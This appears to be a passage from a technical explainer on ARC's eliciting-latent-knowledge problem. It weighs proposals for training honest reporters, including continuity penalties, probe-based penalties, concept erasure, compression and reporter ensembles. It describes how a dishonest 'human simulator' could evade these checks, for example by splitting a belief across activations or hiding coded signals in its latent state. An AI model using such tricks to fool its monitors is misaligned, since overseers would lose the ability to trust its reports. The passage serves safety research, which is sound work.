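*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a describer reports what the target model knows or only the text it has read. The researchers taught the target model facts that the describer did not have, then asked questions that required those facts. They concluded that describers may fail unless the input text alone contains the answer. A describer that only recovers the input text from the activation resembles a human simulator, which extracts only the video from the latent state.

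Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something closer to the original sensitivity test. They altered the activations of a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. In all six kinds of test, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the representation was stronger and less often when it was weaker. This happened even in tests where the model never wrote that it might be in an evaluation.

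Changes in the expected direction are better evidence than variation alone, because an arbitrary seed would not produce them. But Šekrst and Geld note that the descriptions would change in the same way if the model were only representing that a prompt looks artificial or follows a benchmark's format. The test also depends on the researchers knowing what their alteration meant, and in the SmartVault, the owner does not know which changes to the latent state correspond to a theft.

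### Small changes in the world

The second requirement is that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. Sam Marks's contest entry, the series of robberies in which the screen goes up twice as fast each time, is an attempt to use this. The screen takes 1/256 of a second (3.9 milliseconds) on the ninth attempt and 1.95 milliseconds on the tenth.

Suppose the camera takes 400 frames per second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. The ninth screen takes longer than that to raise, so at least one frame shows it partly raised. The robber can raise the tenth between two frames with the right timing.

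| Attempt | Time to raise the screen | Frames that show it going up | Translator: is the diamond in the room? | Simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | About 400 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 s | About 200 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 s | About 100 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.0039 s | 1 or 2 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.00195 s | 0 | No | Yes |

The simulator changes its answer because a human would no longer see anything wrong. The Alignment Research Center explains that the simulator infers the state of the world from the observation, and that this inference can jump even when the observation changes smoothly with the world. For example, the hand of a clock with only an hour hand moves smoothly, but the time someone reads from it jumps from nearly 12 hours to zero as the hand passes the top.

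The designers could penalize such jumps by comparing pairs of inputs with similar latent states h₁ and h₂:

penalty = average over pairs of D(R(h₁), R(h₂)) / d(h₁, h₂)

Here R(h) is the reporter's answer, D is the distance between the two answers, and d is the distance between the latent states. Suppose the answer is the probability that the diamond is in the room, and d is the difference in seconds between the times the two screens take to go up. The translator might answer 1% on both the ninth and tenth attempts, so its ratio is zero. If the simulator goes from 1% to 99%, its ratio is 0.98 / 0.00195, or about 500.

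With the continuity penalty, the designers can use clear cases to teach the reporter about an unclear one. People can label the first nine attempts, and the continuity requirement extends their answer to the tenth. The penalty also needs only a distance, whereas Christiano's earlier test required someone to map each change in the human's model to one in the predictor's, which was difficult.

Some honest answers should change abruptly, though. A tiny push can knock a diamond off a pedestal and flip the answer to a yes-or-no question. ARC therefore suggests asking about quantities that people expect to vary smoothly, such as an object's position or orientation.

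The method also needs a series of cases that leads from visible to invisible tampering. ARC asked contest entrants to allow for worlds in which an undetectable plan is not similar to any detectable plan in a way that a human could understand. In such a world, nobody could construct the ninth attempt. The latent states might still be close in a way that only the predictor represents, so the penalty might still work if d measured that closeness.

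### When small changes to the latent state have large effects

The main counterexample is a predictor whose latent state does not change smoothly with the world. Suppose the state is 10,000 words of sentences about the vault, and the distance d between two states is the fraction of words that differ. If one state includes "the diamond is not in the room" and the other is identical except that "not" is missing, d is about 0.0001, even though the diamond is in the room in only one of them.

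If the video is the same in both cases, the human simulator gives the same answer, so its ratio is zero. The translator's answer goes from 1% to 99%, for a ratio of about 9,800. The penalty now favors the simulator because the translator does what the first demand requires. The sensitivity reward and the continuity penalty measure almost the same thing with opposite signs, so the designers can't tell which one to apply without knowing how much the world has changed.

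Researchers might try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, in which nearby states lead to similar observations or develop similarly over time. It isn't clear that every predictor could have one. Even if every predictor could, ARC points out that the properties used to enforce smoothness may themselves change abruptly. Its example is a ball whose position a few seconds from now depends sharply on its momentum.

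For instance, a ball moving towards a ridge 20 centimetres high needs a speed of about 1.98 metres per second to get over it, ignoring friction and spin. At 1.97 it stops just below the top and rolls back, and at 1.99 it continues down the other side. The predictor's latent states in these two cases could be almost identical, yet honest answers about the ball's position a few seconds later must be very different. A rule that requires similar states to have similar futures would penalize a correct predictor here.

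In Abram Demski's contest entry, the designers would pick a question, such as whether the robber entered the room, and find the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter answer differently. They would then recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part, ask the reporter more questions, and have a human judge whether the new answers make sense together. If the reporter is honest, the change should alter how the predictor represents the robbery, and the other answers should change to match.

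This works best if each answer depends on a fixed, small set of the predictor's variables, but a predictor that keeps a list of sentences may store the same fact in a different place each time. A dishonest reporter could also use one fixed part of the latent state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. When someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the robber had entered", and gives the answers a human would give under that supposition. Altering the signal could be a much smaller change than rewriting the predictor's record of the robbery, so the search would choose it, and the answers would pass every test of plausibility.

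Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number but included a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They edited the description of one activation so that it presented even numbers as penalized, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied that change to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the description captures something that affects the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld point out that the change may have worked like an added instruction, so the experiment does not establish that the description had correctly reported a belief.

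### What closeness would need to mean

A distance between two latent states would have to be small when the facts are nearly the same and large when they are different, however the predictor stores them. Ordinary distance between activations does not meet this requirement, because multiplying some activations by ten and dividing the weights that read them by ten changes the distances but not the predictor's forecasts. If the states contain sentences, the distance would also have to give the word "not" much more weight than most other words.

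Measuring distance by how different the predicted videos are would give a real diamond and a perfect fake a distance of zero. Asking people how similar the two situations are would reproduce the human simulator's errors, since people don't know about the hidden tampering. A distance that used a correct translation into human concepts would work, but anyone who had that translation would already have an honest reporter.

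An imperfect distance is useful if it gives the translator a lower penalty than every simpler or faster dishonest reporter, including those that choose their answers to vary smoothly. ARC had not found a distance that did this.

In its later work on mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC suggests comparing the reasons for predictions. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. In ARC's example of a heist, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, and the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Two situations could count as close when the same explanation accounts for the predictor's forecasts in both. The ninth and tenth screens would then be close to each other and far from an ordinary day when the diamond is safe. Turning this into a distance would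 require a way to find and compare explanations inside a trained network, which ARC is still trying to develop.

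## Penalizing reporters that can predict what the human will believe

Consistency and continuity penalties are based on a reporter's answers, which a human simulator can adjust to avoid the penalties. Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed looking inside the reporter instead. A human simulator has to contain a working model of how a person reasons, most of which the direct translator doesn't need. If designers could find such a model inside a reporter, they could penalize the reporter for having it.

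### Looking for the model

The Alignment Research Center describes three ways to look:

- Train an auxiliary network to predict the human's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and see how well it does.
- Change the reporter's parameters until it predicts the human well, and see how large a change that takes.
- Compare the reporter's structure with that of another model that is known to predict people accurately.

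With an auxiliary network, training becomes a contest. Let a(x) be the reporter's activations on an input x, b(x) the human behaviour to predict, A the auxiliary network, and L its prediction error. The objective is

min (over reporters) max (over auxiliary networks) [ answer loss − λ × L(A(a(x)), b(x)) ]

Better predictions by the auxiliary network make L smaller, which raises the expression. Training the reporter lowers the expression, partly by matching the human labels and partly by making the auxiliary network's errors large.

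The version that changes the parameters could use

penalty = −(smallest ‖δ‖² for which the reporter with parameters θ + δ predicts the human well)

where θ stands for the reporter's parameters and δ for the change. A human simulator already produces human opinions, so a tiny δ would do. A translator would have to acquire human inference almost from nothing. The structural comparison is the vaguest of the three, because two networks can do the same computation with different neurons, in a different order and at a different scale, and a useful comparison would have to ignore all of that.

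The auxiliary network also has to be fairly weak. The latent state contains the predicted video, so traces of the video may appear in the activations of an honest reporter too. A powerful network with plenty of training data could recover the video, learn for itself how people interpret videos, and predict what the human will believe whichever reporter it was reading. The designers can prevent this by limiting the network's size or training, but a dishonest reporter can evade a limited network more easily.

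### What the network should predict

The objective also depends on the choice of b(x). Human labels on easy questions don't work as b(x), because the direct translator gives the same answers as the human there. Any network that reads those answers will predict the human perfectly, so both reporters will get the same penalty. The Alignment Research Center therefore notes that "predicting human behaviour" must be defined so that it differs from reporting well. It suggests predicting what humans would answer when they are unsure, since those answers are not in the training set, or predicting something else about them, such as how uncertain they think they are. Designers can easily collect these targets by asking people, unlike the truth about the diamond.

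An honest reporter will often agree with humans, even on questions that humans are unsure about. Suppose a person's best guess on these yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the auxiliary network reads only the reporter's answer. If we measure L in bits and set λ to 0.1, three reporters that match all the labels score as follows.

| Reporter | How often the network predicts the human's guess | L | Answer loss − λ × L |
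|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 80% | 0.72 | −0.072 |
| Reporter that tosses a coin when the human is unsure | 50% | 1 | −0.1 |

The translator scores better than the human simulator under this penalty, as intended. But a reporter that answers at random scores better than the translator, because the translator is penalized for correct answers that people also believe. Subtracting a baseline for ordinary agreement would help only if the designers knew how often people guess correctly in cases where nobody can check.

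The human's uncertainty may be a better target. In the example where the vault repeatedly accesses one memory location and the diamond looks safe, a human gives tampering a probability of about 50%, while the predictor gives it about 99%. The translator can report 99% without representing the human's estimate, but the simulator has to compute that estimate.

Calvin McCarter's entry, which he described as inducing "mind-blindness" in the reporter, used a different target: the activations of a separate human simulator. He would first train this simulator to predict a human's answer and explanation from the predictor's state and a question about what the human believes. A detector network would then learn to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The reporter would train both to answer questions correctly and to make the detector fail.

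McCarter compared activations because a dishonest reporter could pretend to be bad at predicting people, and its weights might even look harmless. He argued that it would be harder for the reporter to simulate people on real inputs without producing internal states that resemble a simulation. His entry received an honorable mention, and he said he had not fully analysed whether it survived the known counterexamples. One difficulty is that his simulator also has to represent ordinary facts, such as that a robber is in the room, and an honest reporter represents those too. Another is that the detector only learns to recognize the simulator it was trained on, and a reporter could simulate people in some other way.

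### The obfuscated human simulator

The breaker can defeat all of these proposals with a deliberately scrambled human simulator. This **obfuscated human simulator** still works out what a human would believe, but its model of the human is hard to extract or reuse for another task.

Cryptographers study an extreme form of this called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs without changing what they do. Suppose one program computes (a + b)² by adding and then squaring, and another computes a² + 2ab + b². They give the same output for every input, and if one is shorter, padding it with useless instructions makes them the same size. After an indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles one of them, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was noticeably better than by guessing. The obfuscator must run in polynomial time, so the scrambled program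 can be at most polynomially larger than the original.

For years, every known construction rested on new assumptions that cryptographers had invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build an obfuscator if four older problems are hard:

- solving linear equations in which every equation contains a small error
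- solving linear equations in which a few equations contain large errors
- telling the output of a certain very simple generator from random bits, where each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits
- a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem, which underlies much of modern encryption, in pairs of linked mathematical groups

These problems would have to be hard even for attackers with more than polynomial time. None of the four has been proved hard, but researchers have studied them for a long time and use them elsewhere in cryptography.

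According to the Alignment Research Center, obfuscation of this kind would make it impossible to adapt a reporter to do essentially anything, except by using it as a black box. The formal guarantee is slightly weaker. Whatever someone can learn from the obfuscated simulator, they could also learn from an obfuscated version of any other program with the same size and the same answers. So if at least one such program hides its model of the human well, the obfuscated simulator does too.

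Nobody needs to suppose that gradient descent would discover modern cryptography, because much simpler scrambling defeats each measurement. Suppose that b is +1 if a human would believe the diamond is safe and −1 if not. The reporter picks a sign u at random, perhaps from some irrelevant activation, and stores two numbers:

u and v = u × b

u and v are each +1 half the time whatever the human believes, so the auxiliary network can't predict b from either one alone, and no weighted sum of the two predicts b better than guessing. The reporter can still recover b by multiplying them, since u × v = b. The designers could test every pair of activations, because 10,000 activations form only about 50 million pairs. But if the reporter splits b among three numbers, there are about 167 billion triples to test, and if it splits b among 20, a search is infeasible unless someone already knows which activations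 to check.

Similar tricks work against the other two measurements. A reporter can spread its model of the human across its parameters so that any small change to them ruins that model, and it can arrange its computation differently from the designers' comparison model.

Scrambling hides how a reporter works but not its answers, so if a simulator answers with the human's best guess b(x), the auxiliary network can read b(x) from the answer. The obfuscated simulator therefore also has to do badly on the prediction task itself, and the Alignment Research Center assumes that the breaker can choose one that does. The coin-tossing reporter in the table does this by simulating people on the questions they are sure about and giving unrelated answers on the others, where no label can correct it.

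An obfuscated simulator may give an auxiliary network no head start in predicting people, because unscrambling it could be far harder than learning to predict them from scratch. The network would then score about as well with the simulator as with the translator, so the designers could not use its score to determine which one they have.

Scrambling increases the computation the simulator needs, but the increase depends on the size of the simulator, not the predictor. In the earlier illustration, using the human's model once takes 1 unit of computation, and a translator that reads a thousandth of the predictor's nodes takes 1 billion. If scrambling made the simulator a million times slower, the simulator would still be a thousand times faster than the translator. A stronger scramble might slow it down more than that, and then the breaker would point to a world with a larger predictor. The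 argument therefore depends on the same pessimistic assumption as before, that translation takes more and more computation as predictors grow. If the translator took only ten times as much computation as the simulator, even modest scrambling could make the simulator slower than the translator.

### Reporters that are easy to adapt

The same counterexample defeats an attempt to repair the specificity penalty. A dishonest reporter can escape that penalty by answering with nonsense unless it is reading the right predictor. Two contest entries therefore proposed also penalizing a reporter if someone could easily transform it into one that works with many predictors. The simulator that checks its predictor would then lose its advantage, because deleting the check is an easy transformation.

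We can see the effect in the earlier example with a predictor of 1,000 units. The penalty there was the reporter's size plus the gap in size between the real predictor and the smallest alternative. Suppose the designers now measure the gap after making whatever easy edits they can to the reporter, then multiply it by 10. Suppose also that the translator's gap is 50 and scrambling adds 1,000 units to a reporter.

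| Reporter | Size | Gap after easy edits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 6,000 | 50 | 6,500 |
| Human simulator | 2,000 | 500 | 7,000 |
| Simulator that checks its predictor | 3,000 | 500 | 8,000 |
| Scrambled version of the checking simulator | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

Without the repair, the checking simulator would have a gap of zero and a penalty of 3,000. The repair raises its penalty to 8,000, so the translator has the lowest penalty until the breaker scrambles the checking simulator. Nobody can then find the check and delete it, because adapting the scrambled reporter to another predictor would be as hard as training a new human simulator. The scrambled reporter works with only one predictor and has the lowest penalty in the table.

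### Keeping the reporter ignorant of people

Designers could also try to stop the reporter from learning what people are like. Christiano considered this in 2021, a few months before the ELK report. He hoped that a model with too little information to predict people would answer honestly instead.

A model could come to imitate people in two ways, and hiding information about people from the predictor addresses only one of them, in which the reporter reuses the predictor's own model of people. A predictor that had never encountered people would have no such model. In practice, however, some information would leak, because anything people have made gives clues to how they reason and which concepts they find natural. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but he would have been quite uncomfortable with the situation.

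The reporter can also learn to predict what people would conclude from observations, as the human simulator in the SmartVault does. Hiding information cannot prevent this, because the labelled questions and answers needed to train the reporter are enough to reveal the human's model.

Christiano's broader worry was that the method relies on keeping certain facts secret from an increasingly sophisticated system. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He saw some promise in adding other machine learning systems to the training process to make it too complex for the AI to predict, which he compared to having a secret key. He concluded that hiding information was probably not a good approach, although it avoided the arguments for pessimism in two of his recent posts, and he might return to it if everything else failed.

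One possibility raised in the discussion that followed was to train a model so that its internal states reveal as little as possible about people. An adversary would try to extract facts about people from those states, and the model would be trained to make it fail. To tell whether the adversary extracted a fact or already knew it, the designers need a fact it could not have known. Cryptographers and statisticians can use a random number for this, but randomizing facts about people would mean rerunning all of training in many worlds where people are different, which nobody can do. If the adversary is free to learn about people on its own, its success is not evidence that the model's states reveal anything about them. If it has little time or computing power, the model may be able to obscure its knowledge of people.

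### Showing the reporter fewer activations

Other proposals let the reporter learn about people but restrict which parts of the latent state it can read. A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs the facts used to compute it. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalizing the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads, to discourage it from reading those computed near the end.

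Their counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the tampering happens, the predictor has not yet computed whether the robber will steal the diamond, but it has already computed enough to determine that no human will notice a theft. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what the human will believe can therefore answer "the diamond is safe" before an honest reporter could answer, and it receives a smaller penalty.

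Contest entrants suggested variations such as penalizing the reporter for the number of activations it reads, or training a reconstructor that sees the same activations and penalizing the reporter if the reconstructor can predict parts of the video. If the reporter chooses which activations to read, the Alignment Research Center thinks essentially the same counterexample applies, because a smaller set of activations, or one that reveals less of the video, will sometimes be enough to determine what the human will believe but not what is true. If the designers fix the set in advance, an honest reporter may find nothing useful in it, because the predictor may not always represent a given fact in the same activations.

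A third option is to give many reporters different random selections of activations, in the hope that some selections allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose the translator needs a million activations and the simulator needs a thousand. The designers can drop only about one activation in a million if the translator is to have a reasonable chance, here 37%, of keeping all the activations it needs. At that rate, the simulator loses any of its thousand activations in only 0.1% of selections. About 1 reporter in 2,700 would be able to translate but not simulate, and nobody would know which ones.

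### Compressing the latent state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal that gives this choice to a separate model. A compressor reads the latent state and produces a shorter summary, Z, and the reporter sees only Z. The summary has to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, S, but not enough for another AI to reconstruct what the camera shows. One way to write the loss is

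loss = answer loss using Z + λ × (how well a reconstructor predicts the video from Z)

The designers could also make Z as small as possible. Either way, they hope that the reporter can still answer honestly but will be too uncertain about the video to predict what a human would believe about it. Compression is more flexible than choosing activations because the compressor can combine and rewrite information.

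In the counterexample, the compressor simulates the human by reading the full latent state, including the video, and computing the probability a human would assign to each possible set of answers to S. It encodes these probabilities as compactly as possible and discards everything else, so the reporter only has to decode them. The reconstructor gets no information about the video beyond what follows from the answers, and the answers contain all of the human's mistakes.

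According to the Alignment Research Center, this encoding is much better than any that would help a translator, because it can discard everything in the latent state that means nothing to people. It can also use the same code for any two situations that look alike to a person, whereas an honest summary has to distinguish a safe diamond from an undetectable theft. In the memory access example, the true answer about tampering would add about 0.08 bits per case on average, while the simulator's answer would add nothing.

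It's unclear whether any computer could do this. The most direct method lists every possible world and adds up the human's probabilities for each set of answers. The number of sets doubles with every extra yes-or-no question, and each set covers many possible worlds, so the compressor would need a shortcut. The breaker has to assume that a good one exists. The center considered this an additional pessimistic assumption and thought the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected the best practical compressor to do something like translation in some places and imitation in others.

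### Measured attempts to remove information

Researchers have tried for years to remove particular information from a network's activations, usually to stop a model from basing decisions on a person's gender or race. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used a min-max objective of the same form as the one above. One part of their network encoded tweets, and another used the encodings to judge whether a tweet was positive or to detect whether it mentioned another user. They trained an adversary to predict a demographic attribute of the tweet's author from the same encodings, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail.

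The adversary's accuracy at guessing race stayed at around 50%, which is chance. But after training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new network to recover race, using the adversary's design and training data. At a point where the adversary scored 49.0%, the new network scored 56.0%, and it scored 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. The other tests gave similar results.

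| Information about the author | Task | Recovered without the adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race | Mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | Mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | Mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Measured by accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, adversarial training removed between 16% and 59% of the recoverable signal. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all of it. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights did not improve on these methods. These networks had no reason to hide information, but they still retained some that the adversary missed and an identical network could find. A designer who watched only the adversary's score would have concluded that the information was gone.

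Later methods offer guarantees. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by the average of its class. If those averages are equal, the classifier's output would be the same for every example, so it could do no better than a constant guess.

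To make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, the method computes

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − average)

Here W rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction when the concept has two values.

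The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the scrambling example, u and v both average zero whatever the human believes, so the method would leave them unchanged, but the information about the human's belief is in how they vary together. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found the same problem in real vision models. After they applied *LEACE* or projected out the concept's direction, a classifier using products of activations could sometimes recover the concept.

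Information can also survive within subgroups. Suppose an activation is +1 if a human believes the diamond is safe and −1 if not, but the signs are reversed on questions about the camera. If half of the questions are about the camera under each belief, the activation averages zero for both beliefs and the method removes nothing. Yet a probe trained only on camera questions can recover the belief perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes protection within each class of the task from protection over the data as a whole.

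Newer methods also remove nonlinear information. *MANCE* (2026) describes one that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations towards its decision boundary. It also describes one that removes the most predictive directions from a large set of nonlinear features. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the erased information became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation, and probe accuracy dropped to nearly chance in some configurations. Strong linear signals interfered with erasure unless the method removed many dimensions or worked in stages.

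The best recent figures come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which tested its edited representations by training several kinds of probe on them from scratch. On short biographies, always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.7% of the time. A four-layer neural network predicted the person's gender with 55.6% accuracy, a support vector machine (a classifier that can draw curved boundaries) with 54.3%, and a method that compares each example with its nearest neighbours with 56.8%. The representations still supported the intended task of identifying the person's profession, with 73% to 75% accuracy. On a harder collection of tweets, the three probes reached 52.9% to 57.3% against a baseline of 50.1%.

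These figures are far better than those from 2018, but they apply only to particular probes. The strongest probe tried gives a lower bound on the information that remains, and a code that splits a belief among 20 activations would defeat all three. An editing method applied to a finished representation also faces an easier problem than the designers of a reporter would, because nothing is training the representation to get past it.

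A probe's score also has to be compared with the right baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven ways of making an image classifier forget one of its ten classes. Two of them reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to 0%, but a linear probe on its activations still identified the class 75% and 70% of the time. With the best method under this test, the probe scored 46%, close to its score on a reference network retrained without the class. A network's activations can therefore help a probe recognize a class even if the network was trained without it. Similarly, an honest reporter's penalty will not be zero, and without an honest reporter to measure, the designers would not know what penalty to aim for.

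Beliefs and facts are also harder to separate than the attributes in most of these experiments. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their main datasets so that an author's race or gender was unrelated to the task. When 80% of the positive tweets instead came from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other, the network's encodings contained more information about the author, and the accuracy of predicting race from them in the sentiment task rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. In the vault, beliefs and facts agree in nearly every ordinary case, so a method that removed all information about the human's beliefs would also remove the correct answers. The designers can only ask for beliefs to be removed in cases where nobody can check them.

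Results from Fel and colleagues give some reason for optimism about what training does in practice. They trained models against probes in vision, medical imaging and language, with language models of up to 32 billion parameters, and then looked for the concept each probe had detected. They found that the concept could move to a direction the original probe did not read, disappear from the layer, or survive in a nonlinear code like u × v. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe found it again, so training had moved the information without scrambling it. They warn that other mechanisms may appear in different settings or at larger scales.

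They also found that the effect on the probe depends on how training uses its score. If gradients flow through the score, training changes the activations directly to lower it. In their experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns a reward by exploiting flaws in a task, this badly degraded the original probe. When the score served only as a reward for the model's outputs, the original probe remained largely reliable. Designers of a reporter could likewise use the auxiliary network's score only as a reward, although the reporter could still learn to evade it. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" for these effects because it suggests an intention to conceal, when gradient descent is only reducing the loss.

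Fel and colleagues also separate what a model represents from what its output depends on. An honest reporter may well represent what people believe, for instance to understand their questions, which is harmless as long as its answers don't depend on it. Their penalty varies a concept inside the network, measures how much the output changes, and squares the result. They tested it on photographs of birds in which every water bird in the training set appears against water and every land bird against land, so a model can fit the labels by recognizing either birds or backgrounds. With the penalty, the model classified even the rarest combinations, such as land birds on water, about as well as the test allows.

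For a reporter, the equivalent would be to change its representation of "a human would believe the diamond is safe" and check that its answer about the diamond stays the same. The direct translator would pass, and an ordinary human simulator would fail. But the designers need to know which direction in the activations represents the human's belief. If they look for it using cases where belief and truth nearly always agree, they may pick the direction that represents the truth and penalize the translator. An obfuscated simulator might not have a direction that represents the human's belief.

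## Requiring separately trained reporters to agree

To find honest reporters, some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed training many reporters on different data or from different random starting points, then keeping those whose answers agree with the rest. This would work if honest reporters agreed because they describe the same facts, while dishonest ones gave different wrong answers. But human simulators all imitate the same labellers, so they all give the same wrong answer about a theft that fools people.

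### Two translators among twenty

Suppose the designers train 20 reporters: 18 human simulators and 2 direct translators. When a robber steals the diamond without leaving a trace, the simulators answer that it is safe and the translators answer that it is gone. Each simulator agrees with 17 of the other 19 reporters, and each translator agrees with 1. If the designers keep the ten reporters that agree most with the others, they discard both translators, the only reporters that answered correctly.

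The Alignment Research Center made two objections to such proposals. First, selecting for agreement can help only if some of the reporters are already translators, and the Center's counterexamples describe worlds where it is hard to get even one. It adds that a single translator would already provide most of the value. Second, if training favours certain human simulators, a test of agreement will also tend to favour them, even when a large group includes some translators.

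If each training run had a 10% chance of producing a translator, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one. Translators would be the majority in fewer than one in a million such sets of 20 runs. Adding a penalty for disagreement to the training loss would make this worse by pushing the few translators towards the simulators' answer.

### Acting on any alarm

Christiano and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite rule for anyone who has to build reporters at short notice. They would train a varied set of reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails afterwards has most likely become something like a human simulator, so its mistake would be to report that nothing is wrong. The designers should therefore take an alarm seriously even if only one reporter raises it and no human would have.

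When several reporters must agree, the designers can take risks with individual ones. They can vary the regularizer, the architecture, the optimization algorithm and the labellers, and train some reporters on very cautious labels and others on deliberately difficult cases. They can also withhold some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, so that it is uncertain what human evaluators can do. If one of these choices favours the human simulator, another may still produce a translator. Christiano and colleagues would probably advise a much more conservative approach if there were only one reporter.

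The cost is more false alarms. If each of the 20 reporters raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

With 100 reporters, the false alarm rate would be 63%. If they all made the same mistakes, it would stay at 1%. Requiring more alarms lowers this rate but also reduces the protection, as the table shows for translators that always notice the theft.

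| Rule for rejecting a plan | Safe plans rejected | Undetectable theft, two translators | Undetectable theft, one translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 18% | Caught | Caught |
| At least two alarms | 1.7% | Caught | Missed, unless another reporter raises a false alarm (17%) |
| A majority of alarms | Almost none | Missed | Missed |

The vault chooses among many candidate plans, so losing 18% of the safe ones may be acceptable. The rule would be a much bigger problem for a system with only one or two workable plans.

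Christiano and colleagues warn that their argument breaks down as soon as designers optimize any of the reporters to say alarming things or to be diverse for the sake of diversity. Suppose 1 plan in 100 hides an undetectable theft. Out of 10,000 plans, the 20 reporters would flag all 100 thefts and about 1,800 safe plans, so about 5% of the flagged plans would be thefts. If a reward for disagreement raised each reporter's false alarm rate to 10%, the group would flag about 8,700 safe plans. About 1.1% of the flagged plans would then be thefts, barely more than the 1% among all plans.

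The rule also needs at least one translator, and nobody can guarantee there will be one. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that such methods would work in practice for translating between the predictor's picture of the world and the human's, but they expected the methods would almost certainly break down for large enough predictors that run their own learning or search processes.

### The number of ways to be dishonest

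One contest entrant suggested looking for outliers by running many reporters on inputs far more varied than the labelled ones and grouping the reporters that behave alike. If translators are rarer than simulators, a small group that behaves differently is more likely to consist of translators.

The answer in the online discussion was that there would be a great many such groups. A human simulator can be modified in exponentially many ways to behave differently outside the training data, and training could still be more likely to produce each modified simulator than a translator.

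This could happen in the earlier example, where the simulator has 2,000 units and the translator has 6,000. Suppose each unit is one bit, and each extra bit halves a reporter's probability. A simulator with 3,000 bits of arbitrary exceptions, such as "if the robber wears a hat, answer that the diamond is gone", would be 5,000 bits long. It would be 2^1,000 times as likely as the translator, and there could be up to 2^3,000 simulators like it. Plain simulators might form the largest group and modified ones nearly all the small groups, so the translators would not stand out as either common or rare.

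The entrant accepted this and concluded that any one feature of the reporters' behaviour would provide almost no evidence. Another participant pointed out that a precise way of recognizing honest reporters could also serve as a regularizer. Regularizing would usually be more efficient than selecting reporters after training, because training that is biased towards bad reporters may produce no good ones to select. The case for selecting afterwards is that feedback during training may reward a reporter for deceiving the designers.

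Another proposal was to have reporters start from different positions and debate until they agreed, on the theory that human simulators would take longer to converge. This requires the simulators to disagree at first, but simulators of the same people would start with the same answer about an undetectable theft and have nothing to debate.

### Staying close to an earlier reporter

Three winning contest entries proposed starting with an honest reporter and keeping it honest. They would train a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize the difference between each reporter and the one before it. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates to do so.

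Suppose a translator for the first predictor takes 1,000 units and a human simulator takes 2,000, so training produces the translator. Each new predictor then adds 500 units to the translator, which reaches 5,500 by the tenth predictor, far more than the simulator. But the reporter remains a translator because each step adds only 500 units, while switching to simulation would take 2,000.

The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for example, it might go from tracking drifting objects to tracking individual cells. The predictor can change smoothly by averaging the two forecasts and gradually giving more weight to the new one. The translator has to change abruptly, because it needs all the machinery for translating the new method as soon as that method has any weight. If that machinery takes 6,000 units and a human simulator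 takes 2,000, adding the simulator instead saves 4,000 units. The result would be a mixed reporter, which translates or simulates depending on how the predictor stores the relevant knowledge.

### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction, a family of payment schemes from economics, uses agreement in a more refined way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a scheme that scores a person's report by how well the belief it implies predicts what someone else will report.

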